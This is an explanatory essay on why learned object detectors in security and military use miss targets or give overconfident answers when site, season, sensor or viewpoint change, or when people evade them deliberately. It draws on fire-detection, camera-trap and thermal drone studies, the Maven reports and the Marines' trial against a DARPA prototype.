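# How learned detectors fail against changed conditions and deliberate evasion in security use, and how they are tested and hardened

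## How a learned detector turns a camera image into an alarm

Object detection is the branch of computer vision in which a program finds the objects in an image and returns the position and kind of each. Security firms, armies and public bodies use such programs to watch fences, airspace and building entrances, partly because guards watching many screens soon lose concentration. Older camera alarms reacted to any movement, so branches, animals and headlights kept setting them off. Newer ones use a detector, a model trained on labelled examples to recognise objects such as people, weapons and vehicles and mark where they appear in an image.

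### From pixels to a guard's decision

A camera on a perimeter fence captures a frame with one person in view. The software receives the frame as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters, converts the grid into candidate boxes, which are rectangles that might enclose an object. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the two common designs. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may hold an object of any kind, then classifies each region and adjusts its edges. A one-stage detector such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") computes boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video.

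Either design produces a list. Each entry holds a box, a class such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In YOLO the score is a product, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives as:

score = P(class | object) × P(object) × IoU

P(object) is the probability that the box contains any object, and P(class | object) is the probability that such an object belongs to a given class, such as person. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover together. In live use there is no true box to compare against, so the network can only estimate the IoU. The score is the product of the three values, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75 give 0.54. A low score can therefore come from weak evidence of a person or from a badly placed box around a clearly visible one.

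A detector can produce thousands of boxes for a single image, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes, and many of them overlap. Most systems remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the best remaining box. Some newer models skip this step. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) gives the example of SAM3, which outlines objects and is designed to avoid producing duplicates.

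The operator's main control is the alarm threshold, the score above which a finding raises an alarm. A system also needs a rule for turning the scores of several boxes into one decision. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compares three such rules on camera images of fires. The standard rule takes the highest score in the image. Another, called noisy-OR, combines the scores, so several weak boxes can raise an alarm together. Three boxes at 0.3 each give 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, which is enough for an alarm at a threshold of 0.5. Under the standard rule, the same image scores 0.3 and raises no alarm. Working systems may also pool evidence over successive frames or several sensors.

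Sandia National Laboratories (2015), a US government laboratory that evaluates security sensors, explains in its training notes that a detection becomes a true alarm only after it has been assessed, usually by a guard who looks at the video. The chance of catching an intruder is therefore the chance that the sensor responds multiplied by the chance that the guard judges correctly. If a detector responds to 90% of intruders and guards recognise 80% of real alarms, together they catch 72% of intruders. The two factors also affect each other. Sandia warns of a "cry wolf" effect, in which frequent harmless alarms lower the chance of detection.

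### Training by average error

The parameters get their values from examples. People draw boxes around the objects in a large collection of images and label each one; these labelled examples are the training data. The training program runs the network on a few images, compares the output with the human labels and computes a loss, a number that grows when boxes land in the wrong place or carry the wrong class. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes supervised learning in these terms: a training algorithm takes labelled data and optimises the model to minimise a loss function. For N images x₁ … x_N with labels y₁ … y_N, and a network f with parameters θ, training searches for the θ that minimises the average

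(1/N) × Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Common cases dominate this sum. Suppose that 99 of every 100 labelled people walk upright and one crawls. If a parameter change lowers the loss by 0.02 for each walker and raises it by 1 for the crawler, the total falls by 0.98 (99 × 0.02 − 1). Training counts this as an improvement, even though the detector has become worse at finding crawlers.

Cases missing from the training data do not affect the average loss. Suppose the data contain no crawling people, and two networks give identical outputs on every training image, but one detects crawlers and the other misses them. Their average loss is the same, so the formula does not favor either. Training may well produce a network that detects crawlers, since a crawling person shares some cues with a walking one. (A cue is a feature of the input, such as outline, texture or background, on which the score depends.) It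 may equally produce one that depends on an upright outline.

Engineers normally hold back some of their images to test the finished detector. This test catches a network that has merely memorised its examples, but it doesn't cover situations missing from the training images, because the held-back images usually come from the same cameras and show people doing the same things. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that learned models in general can fail in counterintuitive ways, and that error on held-out data may not reveal these failures.

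### What the threshold trades

At a given threshold, an alarm system's detection rate is the share of real targets that raise an alarm, and its false alarm rate is the share of target-free images that raise one. Targets that raise no alarm are misses. Raising the threshold lowers each rate or leaves it unchanged, and lowering the threshold does the opposite. An operator who wants fewer misses from the same detector therefore generally has to accept more false alarms.

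Sandireddy measured this trade-off by running two small YOLO models on 4,306 test images from D-Fire, a public collection of fire and smoke scenes. The figures below use the standard rule, which takes the highest score in the image.

| Threshold | YOLOv8n misses | YOLOv8n false alarms | YOLOv5s misses | YOLOv5s false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| Fixed at 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
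| Chosen for at most 5% misses | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Chosen for at most 1% misses | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

The same threshold of 0.5 gives one model twice the misses of the other, so an operator who swaps detectors and keeps the threshold changes the miss rate without knowing it. This happens because a confidence score need not equal the chance that the finding is right. A detector is called calibrated when the two match, so that findings with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors built on deep networks are generally not calibrated, even under familiar conditions. Small objects, which on a perimeter camera are often just distant ones, can receive scores below their true chance of being right, as *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*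 (2026) found in detectors that accept free-text object names.

The lower two rows of the table come from a simple method that avoids the problem. Suppose an operator has 1,000 images with fire or smoke and will tolerate 5% misses. The operator sorts the images by score and sets the threshold at the 50th lowest score. If a new fire or smoke image comes from the same source as the 1,000, it is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,001 possible ranks, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. The method needs no calibrated scores, but this limit may not hold for images from a different source.

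Lowering the threshold cannot recover an object for which the detector produced no box. Sandireddy's worst misses, including a tiny fire on the horizon and a faint plume in haze, all scored 0.00. The bottom row has so many false alarms because the threshold has to drop almost to zero to catch the last few hard images, and at that level fog, clouds and wall lamps also trigger alarms.

Even a false-alarm rate of a few per cent is high for a camera that runs continuously. At one frame per second, a rate of 2.4% per frame would mean about 2,070 alarms a day if each frame counted separately. A real camera would produce fewer, because D-Fire's target-free images are unusually confusing and neighbouring frames resemble each other. The number would still have to be far lower to meet the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design goal for perimeter sensors, which Russell (2025) cites in *Plan for the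 Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* as no more than one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day. In Sandia's notes, a rabbit seen on the video causes a nuisance alarm, while an alarm from an unknown source is a false alarm in the narrow sense. The wider definition above covers both. Since real intruders are rare, most alarms at many sites will be nuisance or false alarms.

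Operators move the threshold under pressure, often just after a miss. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, described one case in a complaint against Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through weapon scanners to schools. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, twice its earlier level according to Gizmodo's account of the court filing. The FTC filed these allegations together with a proposed settlement. They are consistent with how a threshold works, because raising the sensitivity triggers more alarms without making the scanner better at telling a knife from a laptop.

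### Three sources of failure

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of the training data and those of use. It can happen without anyone intending it, as when leaves fall, a contractor replaces a lens or fog comes in. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of detectors for road scenes and concludes that the main harm from such changes, at a detector's chosen threshold, is more misses. Both studies had tuned their thresholds once, on images like the training data, and kept them under the new conditions, where the miss rate was no longer guaranteed. The 50th-lowest-score method fails in the same way, because images from a foggy week do not come from the same source as the thousand clear ones. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that under changed conditions a detector may also give high scores to wrong findings or low scores to correct ones.

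In an unusual approach, a person moves, poses or covers themselves in a way that the training data did not contain, without computing anything from the model. US Marines did this in a trial of a prototype detector. The approach takes imagination and perhaps a few attempts. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of people fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that sorts photographs into hot dogs and everything else, with staged pictures and apparently no expertise in machine learning. They also point out that an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

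To make an adversarial pattern, an attacker takes a model, either the target or a stand-in for it, and computationally searches for a printed or worn pattern that changes the output. In the basic form that Gilmer and colleagues give, the attacker looks for the change δ to an image x that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, within some limit on δ. The attacker thus adjusts the image to raise the loss that training lowers by adjusting the model's parameters. To hide a person, the pattern has to bring the score of every box on that person below the alarm threshold. NIST classifies such attacks by what the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, to black-box attacks, where the attacker has, at most, little more than the ability to submit inputs and read the results.

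The sources can combine, and a miss at the fence looks the same whichever one produced it, but the remedy depends on the source. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and use for retraining. Defenders can handle fog and crawling this way once somebody has thought of them. A pattern computed against the model can change after each retraining, because the attacker can repeat the computation on the new version.

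### Average performance and an opponent's choice

Suppose a test set in which 90% of the people walk and 10% crawl. The detector finds 99% of the walkers and 20% of the crawlers. Its average detection rate is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.911

or 91.1%. The figure is correct, and it is the right one for people who walk and crawl in those proportions. An intruder who knows to crawl faces 20%. The average depends on the make-up of the test set as much as on the detector: with 1% crawlers instead of 10%, the same detector would score 98.2%, and the crawling intruder would still face 20%.

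Measurements of Sandireddy's fire alarms show the effect. With the threshold set to catch 95% of all images with fire or smoke, both models met the target overall but caught only 91.8% and 91.4% of the images that showed smoke alone. Higher catch rates in the other categories made up the difference. The average is at least meaningful for fires, because they don't adapt to evade a camera, but an intruder can deliberately exploit the conditions in which the detector misses most often.

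How much the choice helps depends on what the intruder knows. Gilmer and colleagues describe a minimal "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the detector makes an error. Against the detector above, this works 8.9% of the time, while deliberate crawling works 80% of the time. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, argues separately in the same paper that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. On that view, crawling matters more because an intruder can plan on its 80% success rate, while the 1% of walkers the detector misses may be of little use to anyone if the misses follow no pattern.

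A buyer who compares only average detection rates can choose the worse detector. Suppose a rival detector finds 93% of walkers and 70% of crawlers. It averages 90.7% on the original test set, slightly below the first detector's 91.1%. Now suppose that a share q of intruders know and exploit each detector's weak spot, while the rest behave like those in the test set. The first detector then catches a fraction 0.911 − 0.711q of intruders and the rival catches 0.907 − 0.207q, so the rival does better once q exceeds about 0.8%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for image classifiers, in which a hardened model that made more errors on ordinary images was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Past intrusions are a poor guide to q, because q rises as word of a weakness spreads.

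Physical security engineers dealt with this problem before learned detectors arrived. Sandia's notes call a detection probability "useless" unless the testing criteria are well described, and say that it depends partly on the adversary's capabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design goal, as Russell cites it, is that a perimeter system should detect a person who walks, runs, crawls, jumps or rolls through. According to Sandia, 30 detections in 30 trials support a claim of 90% detection at 95% confidence. Supporting that claim separately for each of the five movements would take 150 trials without a miss. An average over 150 mixed trials would not establish it for any one movement.

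## What changes of site, season, sensor and viewpoint do to detection

A detection rate measures performance at the site, in the season and with the camera that supplied the test images. Thirty detections in thirty trials on dry July afternoons are evidence of how well a detector works with that camera in those conditions. The same detector may do better or worse in January, at another fence or with a new lens, depending partly on the cues it learned to rely on in training.

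### Why training favours shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the object. Training cannot separate shortcuts from proper cues, because the detector can learn any cue that lowers the average loss, whether it comes from the object, the ground under it or the colour of the light.

Suppose a contractor films equal numbers of vehicles and empty scenes, with the vehicles mostly on a gravel road and the empty scenes mostly on grass. The vehicles are often small or half hidden, so a cue based on their outline matches the label in only 80% of images, while the presence or absence of gravel matches it in 95%. Suppose also that the two cues go wrong independently. With the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, a model that relies on the outline alone can reduce its average loss to 0.50. If it also uses the gravel, it can reach 0.16, so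 training pushes it towards the gravel.

The best model for these images multiplies the odds from the two cues. A visible outline counts 4 to 1 in favour of a vehicle (0.80/0.20), and grass counts 19 to 1 against (0.95/0.05). A vehicle with a visible outline therefore gets odds of 4 to 19 on grass, or a score of 0.17, while on gravel it would score 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, the model's answer depends only on the ground. The model would be 95% accurate on held-back images from the same site. At a new site covered in grass, it would miss every vehicle, although a model that used only the outline would find 80% of them.

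Real networks weigh many cues and seldom fail this completely, but they show the same dependence in practice. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the service failed.

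Detectors can also learn shortcuts from security footage, such as the time, compass heading or aiming mark that many thermal cameras write into the picture. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained drone detectors on such footage and found false detections on stray characters of this text, which suggests that the detectors had learned to use the text as a cue. If so, an installer who turned these markings off or moved them to another corner would change the detector's behaviour.

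The best-known example of a shortcut is probably not a real case. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks among trees. It passed its test on held-back photographs but failed on new ones, because all the photographs with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and all those without tanks on a sunny day. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story dating back to 1992, found no primary source for it. The versions also contradict each other. In some, the tanks appear in sunshine, and in others under cloud. In some, the network separates American tanks from Soviet ones, morning from afternoon, or two differently developed rolls of film.

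The documented project closest to the story is one that Laveen Kanal and a colleague ran at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and a related technical report describes an image-processing step that removed absolute brightness. According to the essay, the story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised at a conference in the 1960s. Over thirty years of retelling, a guess about what might have gone wrong seems to have become an account of a real failure. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, comes from a real experiment, but the researchers had deliberately trained that network badly to see whether people would notice.

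### Camera traps at new locations

Beery and her co-authors ran a better-controlled test than the one with cows, using images from camera traps. These cameras fire when something warm or moving passes, and biologists leave them at fixed spots for long periods. Each camera keeps the same background, and no photographer chooses the shot. The 57,868 images came from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, in a region small enough that the animals and plants stay much the same from one camera to the next. The team trained on ten locations, used one more to choose between versions of the model, and kept nine for testing. At the ten training locations, they used pictures from even days for training and odd days for testing. They had earlier tried splitting the data at a single date, but that brought in seasonal changes of vegetation and species, which they wanted to keep out.

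They tested a classifier that had to name the species and a detector that had to draw a box around the animal, whatever its species. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), a number between 0 and 1 that summarises what share of the targets a detector finds and what share of its detections are correct, across all thresholds.

| Task and measure | Training locations | New locations |
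|---|---|---|
| Naming the species, whole image (error) | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Naming the species, image cropped to the animal (error) | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Finding the animal, single frames (mAP) | 0.77–0.78 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Finding the animal, most confident frame of each sequence (mAP) | 0.85–0.86 | 0.84–0.85 |

Errors in naming the species more than doubled at new locations. Cropping removed most of the background and lowered the error everywhere, but the relative increase at new locations was slightly larger with cropped images than with whole ones, so background alone cannot explain it. Camera model, lighting and angle of view also differ between locations. These differences still affect cropped images, which also include a strip of scenery around the animal.

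More training images from the same places helped little. The classifier correctly identified 80.6% of the cropped animals at new locations when trained on a quarter of the images, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. Beery and colleagues estimate that it would need 10,000 training examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new locations that it reached with 500 at familiar ones.

The detector lost much less, and almost nothing when it could use several frames of the same animal. This result is more relevant to a fence camera, which has to find a person but not identify them. However, mAP overstates the detector's usefulness here because it averages over thresholds that no security operator would use. Finding 95% of the animals required a threshold so low that only 1% of detections were correct. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019)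 separated the two tasks, using one general animal detector in every region and training only the species classifier afresh. They did this after seeing accuracy collapse in some new regions where both the background and the species had changed.

### Shifted scores and a fixed threshold

A worked example shows what a change of site does to an alarm. Take the raw scores, before the network compresses them into the range from 0 to 1. At the home site, targets score around 2 and background scores around −1, and both scatter around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 0.72. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

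detection rate = Φ(2 − 0.72) = Φ(1.28) = 90%

false alarm rate = Φ(−1 − 0.72) = Φ(−1.72) = 4.3%

At a new site, the camera hangs higher and people look smaller, so targets score around 1 while the background scores as before. The detection rate falls to Φ(0.28), or 61%. The guard sees no sign of the drop, because false alarms arrive at the usual rate and missed intruders go unnoticed unless somebody discovers them another way. To restore 90% detection, the operator must lower the threshold to −0.28, which raises the false alarm rate to 23.6%, more than five times the earlier rate.

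If a replacement camera lowers every score by 1, for the background as well as the targets, detection again falls to 61%, but false alarms also fall, to 0.3%. The operator can fully correct this by lowering the threshold by 1, which restores the original 90% detection and 4.3% false alarms because target and background scores are still 3 apart. At the site with the higher camera they are only 2 apart, and changing the threshold cannot restore the lost separation.

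A drop in false alarms after a change of equipment may be a bad sign, since it can mean that all scores have fallen, including those of real targets. To find out whether target scores have fallen too, an operator needs images of real targets from the new site, because footage of an empty fence gives only the background scores.

### Seasons and weather

Seasons change the images from a fixed camera. *Seasons in Drift* (Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, 2021) presents 298 hours of video, spread over eight months, from a single thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark. Thermal cameras show differences in heat as differences in brightness. A person on a cold quay in February stands out clearly as lighter than the ground. In warmer months the contrast shrinks and can reverse, so that people look darker than their surroundings.

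Two detectors trained to find people on 100 frames from February performed worse on frames from April and August than on frames from January. Each test month had 100 frames. YOLOv5's mAP was 0.79 in January, 0.49 in April and 0.48 in August, and Faster R-CNN's was 0.64, 0.26 and 0.32. The August frames were recorded in 2020, before the February 2021 training frames, so the drop reflects the season, not an ageing camera.

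Temperature explains only part of the drop in accuracy. April averaged 4.5°C, five degrees warmer than February, and August averaged 17°C, yet the detectors did about equally badly in both months. April was also the dampest month, with a relative humidity of 97%. Across the test frames, accuracy had a correlation with temperature of 0.26 for YOLOv5 and 0.35 for Faster R-CNN, and with humidity of 0.26 and 0.46. Wind speed and rainfall showed no clear relation to accuracy. Choosing the 100 training frames from the whole of February instead of its coldest day did not help either detector. Adding frames from a week in March did help, but it also doubled the amount of training data.

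The exact figures deserve little weight because the sample is only a hundred frames from one harbour. The size and direction of the drop are more believable because two detectors of different design show the same pattern. ChaLearn's *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)* describes a later version of the recordings with 1,689 labelled clips, which allows much larger tests.

Weather is harder to study than season because nobody can film the same flight or intruder in both sunshine and a snowstorm. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) therefore used a game engine to re-render computer-generated scenes of drones over city streets with rain, fog, snow or falling leaves, without changing the camera or the drone's path. They then ran both versions through YOLO detectors that had not been trained on bad weather, so any difference in detection came from the changed appearance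 of the scene.

Snow raised the miss rate by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7. The share of false findings hardly changed in either. In the terms of the worked example, target scores fell while background scores stayed the same, which is the change that a guard cannot see. Rain reduced overall accuracy less than snow or fog did. Falling leaves had little effect on overall accuracy but raised the share of false findings. The experiment isolates the cause well, but its weather is rendered and omits effects such as drops on the lens. Lenhard and her co-authors name the shortage of real drone footage in bad weather as a main limitation.

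In the same study, a detector trained mostly on images of trees in full leaf missed fewer drones in winter than in summer. The detector was built for cluttered backgrounds, and cameras at two real urban sites recorded drones from the same positions in both seasons. The share of drones missed fell from 31% in summer to 21% in winter at one site, and from 7.6% to 2.5% at the other, probably because bare branches give a small drone less to blend into. At the second site, however, false findings rose from 1.0% in summer to 5.4% in winter. An operator therefore cannot assume that a detector works best in the season it was trained on, and has to test it in both.

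### A new site and a new camera

Some of the most recent measurements of how detectors perform when site and equipment change together also come from drone detection. In the thermal benchmark, Lenhard and colleagues trained a YOLOv8 detector on one public collection of thermal video at a time and tested it on all of them. The largest, CST Anti-UAV, covers many settings, seasons and weather conditions. In Hamburg2, two cameras, a FLIR and an InfraTec, filmed the same flights simultaneously. Its training footage shows a harbour, and its test footage shows a university campus. LRDDv3 was filmed from a drone in false colour, while the other collections are in greyscale.

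The table gives the results of the detector that trained on CST, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Test footage | mAP | Drones missed |
|---|---|---|
| CST, new recordings | 0.75 | 54% |
| Hamburg2, FLIR camera | 0.75 | 60% |
| Hamburg2, InfraTec camera | 0.54 | 93% |
| LRDDv3, false colour, filmed from the air | 0.01 | 99.9% |

With the InfraTec camera, the detector lost nearly all of its performance at the threshold in use, but its mAP fell by only about a quarter. A buyer who read only the mAP column would underestimate the loss. A general fall in confidence scores would produce this pattern, and if that was the cause, a new threshold could recover part of the loss. No threshold seems likely to fix the result in the last row. The false colours are an obvious possible cause, but the viewing angle and the scenery also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour.

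The two Hamburg cameras come closest to a test of the sensor alone, although they stood at different spots and had different fields of view. A detector trained on InfraTec footage scored 0.61 on the FLIR, almost the same as the 0.63 of a detector trained on the FLIR itself. A detector trained on FLIR footage scored only 0.46 on the InfraTec, against 0.69 for one trained on the InfraTec. The harm from swapping cameras may therefore depend heavily on the direction of the swap, and an operator could not predict it from the cameras' data sheets. Images from a single camera can also change from moment to moment, because many thermal cameras adjust their contrast automatically. In one sequence, a detector lost a drone right after such an adjustment, although the drone remained visible in the following frames.

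Local training data did not guarantee the best result at a new site. The detector trained on harbour data from both test cameras missed 76% of the drones on the campus. The detector trained on the larger and more varied CST collection missed 64% there, although it had not trained on data from either camera.

Using a newer model changed the results less than using different training data. Lenhard and colleagues trained seven versions of YOLOv8 (2023) and YOLO11 (2024) on CST, and their mAP on new CST recordings ranged from 0.65 to 0.76. When one model was trained on different collections, its mAP ranged from 0.13 to 0.75. Of the seven versions, the one with the fewest misses missed 42% of the drones, and 37% of its detections were false. The largest YOLO11 missed 47% of the drones, but fewer than 5% of its detections were false.

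These averages cover widely different conditions, and an opponent can choose among them. The YOLOv8 detector missed 12% of drones over water and 22% against the sky, but 64% in front of buildings and 68% in urban areas. Buildings appeared in 43% of the training frames, so a shortage of examples does not explain the poor result there. When a drone's temperature was close to that of its surroundings, the miss rate rose from 38% to 65%. Distance also raised the miss rate, from 34% for drones between 16 and 32 pixels across to 71% for those covering less than 8 by 8 pixels. Good performance over a lake may therefore be a poor guide to how the same detector will perform over a city, even with the same camera.

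All these figures measure detection in single frames. A system that tracks objects through a video gets many chances to detect each drone, so its rate of missed intrusions could be much lower.

### Confident and wrong after a change of viewpoint

The cases so far concern missed targets, but detectors can also give wrong answers with high confidence scores. The most quoted example is a US Air Force test, which the military news site Defense One reported in 2021 under the title *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that worked well on data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then tested it on data from another sensor, used to find several missiles from almost directly above. By Simpson's account, the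 program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

A calibrated detector would have reported about 25%. The raw scores of the worked example can show how a detector loses its calibration. Suppose that half of the candidate objects at the home site are real targets. For two bell curves centred on 2 and −1, a raw score x then corresponds to odds of e^(3x − 1.5) that the candidate is a target. A score of 1.23 gives odds of about 9 to 1, or 90%. An engineer who checks this figure on held-back images from the home site will find it correct.

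Now a new sensor makes the clutter look more like targets, so background scores centre on 0 instead of −1. The odds become e^(2x − 2), and the same score of 1.23 means a 61% chance that the candidate is a target. If real targets are also rarer at the new site, say one candidate in ten instead of one in two, the chance drops to 15%. The detector still reports 90%, because training at the old site fixed the parameters that convert evidence to confidence, and nothing in a new image corrects them.

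Confidence can also be too low. If the average background score stays at −1 but the average target score falls to 1, a raw score of 0.72 corresponds to an 81% chance of a target at the new site, compared with 66% at the original site. The right correction depends on which scores shifted, so an operator can't discount all scores by a fixed amount when conditions change.

This matters wherever people use confidence scores to decide which findings to check. A rule that sends findings below 80% to an analyst and accepts the rest would have accepted the Air Force program's errors, if their scores were as high as Simpson's remark suggests. Warning analysts that an input looks unfamiliar requires a separate check.

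The case is thin evidence because it rests on one officer's spoken summary, with no published report, number of images or definition of "accurate". Simpson gave no figure for the program's performance on the first sensor, so the size of the drop is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and any of them could have caused most of the drop. The program was also experimental. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such systems. The usual remedy is more data, but armies have far fewer pictures of an opponent's missiles, from far fewer angles, than car makers have of pedestrians.

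### What is known about Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and satellite images, has been in operational use for years. Its best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

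These figures fit the pattern of the experiments above, but they support few further conclusions. A single percentage for "correctly identified" does not separate misses from false alarms or from a tank labelled as a truck, and it depends on the mix of objects in the test. Air Force Times gives no figure for analysts in bad weather. People also see less through cloud and snow, so it is unclear whether the gap between analyst and machine widens there. The data are also at least two years old, and the system's makers keep changing it.

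The article that repeated these figures was about a missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. The strike killed at least 168 people, and members of Congress asked whether Maven had picked the target. The Pentagon had given no official explanation when the article appeared, but the reporting it cites points to outdated intelligence that people had compiled and not corrected after the school separated from a neighbouring military compound. Nothing in that account involves a detector misreading an image, so the strike is not evidence about distribution shift.

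*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines. It says the background behind people had changed, from dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan to thick green jungle in the Philippines. This makes it the closest reported military counterpart to the camera traps, with a larger drop than for Beery's detector, but the review does not define success or give the number of images compared. The models also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Those tanks no longer matched the training examples, although the site and camera could have been familiar.

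## People in unfamiliar postures or under cover

Phil Root, who managed the Squad X programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, but a walking person looks different from a standing one, and a person with a weapon looks different again. The best-known demonstration of this problem is a game that eight US Marines played against one of his programme's prototypes.

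### The Marines' trial

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), largely through Root's recollections. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, DARPA wanted a system that could find people in cities and warn an infantry squad when someone approached. A squad of Marines walked around in front of the sensor for six days to supply the training data.

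On the seventh day, Root wanted to see what would happen if the Marines tried to win. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) adds that the robot was in the centre of a traffic circle, and any Marine who touched it without being detected would win. Eight tried, and by Root's account the system detected none of them.

Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more approached under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it with only his smile showing, according to the passages that Futurism quotes. Press reports of the book don't describe how the other three approached.

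Scharre attributes the failure to distribution shift, since the training data showed only people walking. This is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it. Business Insider presents the explanation as Scharre's own, whereas PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* attributes it to Root, which matters because Root was in a better position to know what the system had learned.

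The model, the alarm threshold, the number of training images and the records of the trial are not public. Most importantly, no account reports how many ordinary walkers the system detected on the seventh day, at the same distances and with the same settings. If it detected nearly all of them, the tricks defeated a working detector, but if it detected only half, some of the eight Marines might have reached the robot by walking normally. Eight misses are also a small sample, especially since at least two of the Marines shared a box.

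A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to "an early prototype test" in a programme called Squad X Core Technologies. The spokesperson said the team's next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment. DARPA gave no figures, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

The date of the trial is also unclear. C4ISRNET (2015) reported that nine firms had won contracts under the programme, whose aims included detecting threats automatically at up to 1,000 metres. By the time of DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018), Marines were using the programme's sensing tools in larger field tests. An early prototype therefore probably dates from between 2015 and 2018, which would make it at least four years old when the book came out. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what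 AI could do in 2023. But he expects the underlying problem to last, because armies face opponents who keep adapting and training data will always leave out some cases.

The Marines knew that the training data consisted of people walking because they had supplied it themselves. An intruder at a warehouse would usually not know what the detector was trained on, but could still guess that the training data included few people somersaulting.

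The failures in the trial were embarrassing but useful to the developers. After later Squad X tests in early 2019, a Marine adviser quoted in DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) said that taking part let Marines see "what it can do and, more specifically, what it can't do".

### Which cues each trick removes

Six days of walking produce examples in which several cues always appear together. A toy detector with two of them, an upright outline and visible limbs, shows why that is a problem. Each cue counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the raw score is

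s = a × (upright outline) + b × (limbs) − 2

The detector converts the raw score s into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Every Marine in the training data shows both cues, and every empty scene shows neither. If a and b add to 6, a walking Marine gets a raw score of 4, or a confidence of 0.98, and an empty scene gets −2, or 0.12. These scores depend only on the sum of a and b, so a detector that relies mostly on limbs fits the training data as well as one that relies mostly on the outline.

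A somersaulting Marine still has visible limbs but no upright outline. If the detector gives more weight to limbs (a = 1, b = 5), he scores 0.95 and raises an alarm. If it gives more weight to the outline (a = 5, b = 1), he scores 0.27, below a threshold of 0.5, and is missed. Distance probably makes the second case more likely. At 300 metres, arms and legs may cover only a few pixels while the upright shape remains visible, so training gives more weight to the outline because it matches the label more reliably. If the system also used movement over time, somersaulting would have removed the rhythm of walking as well.

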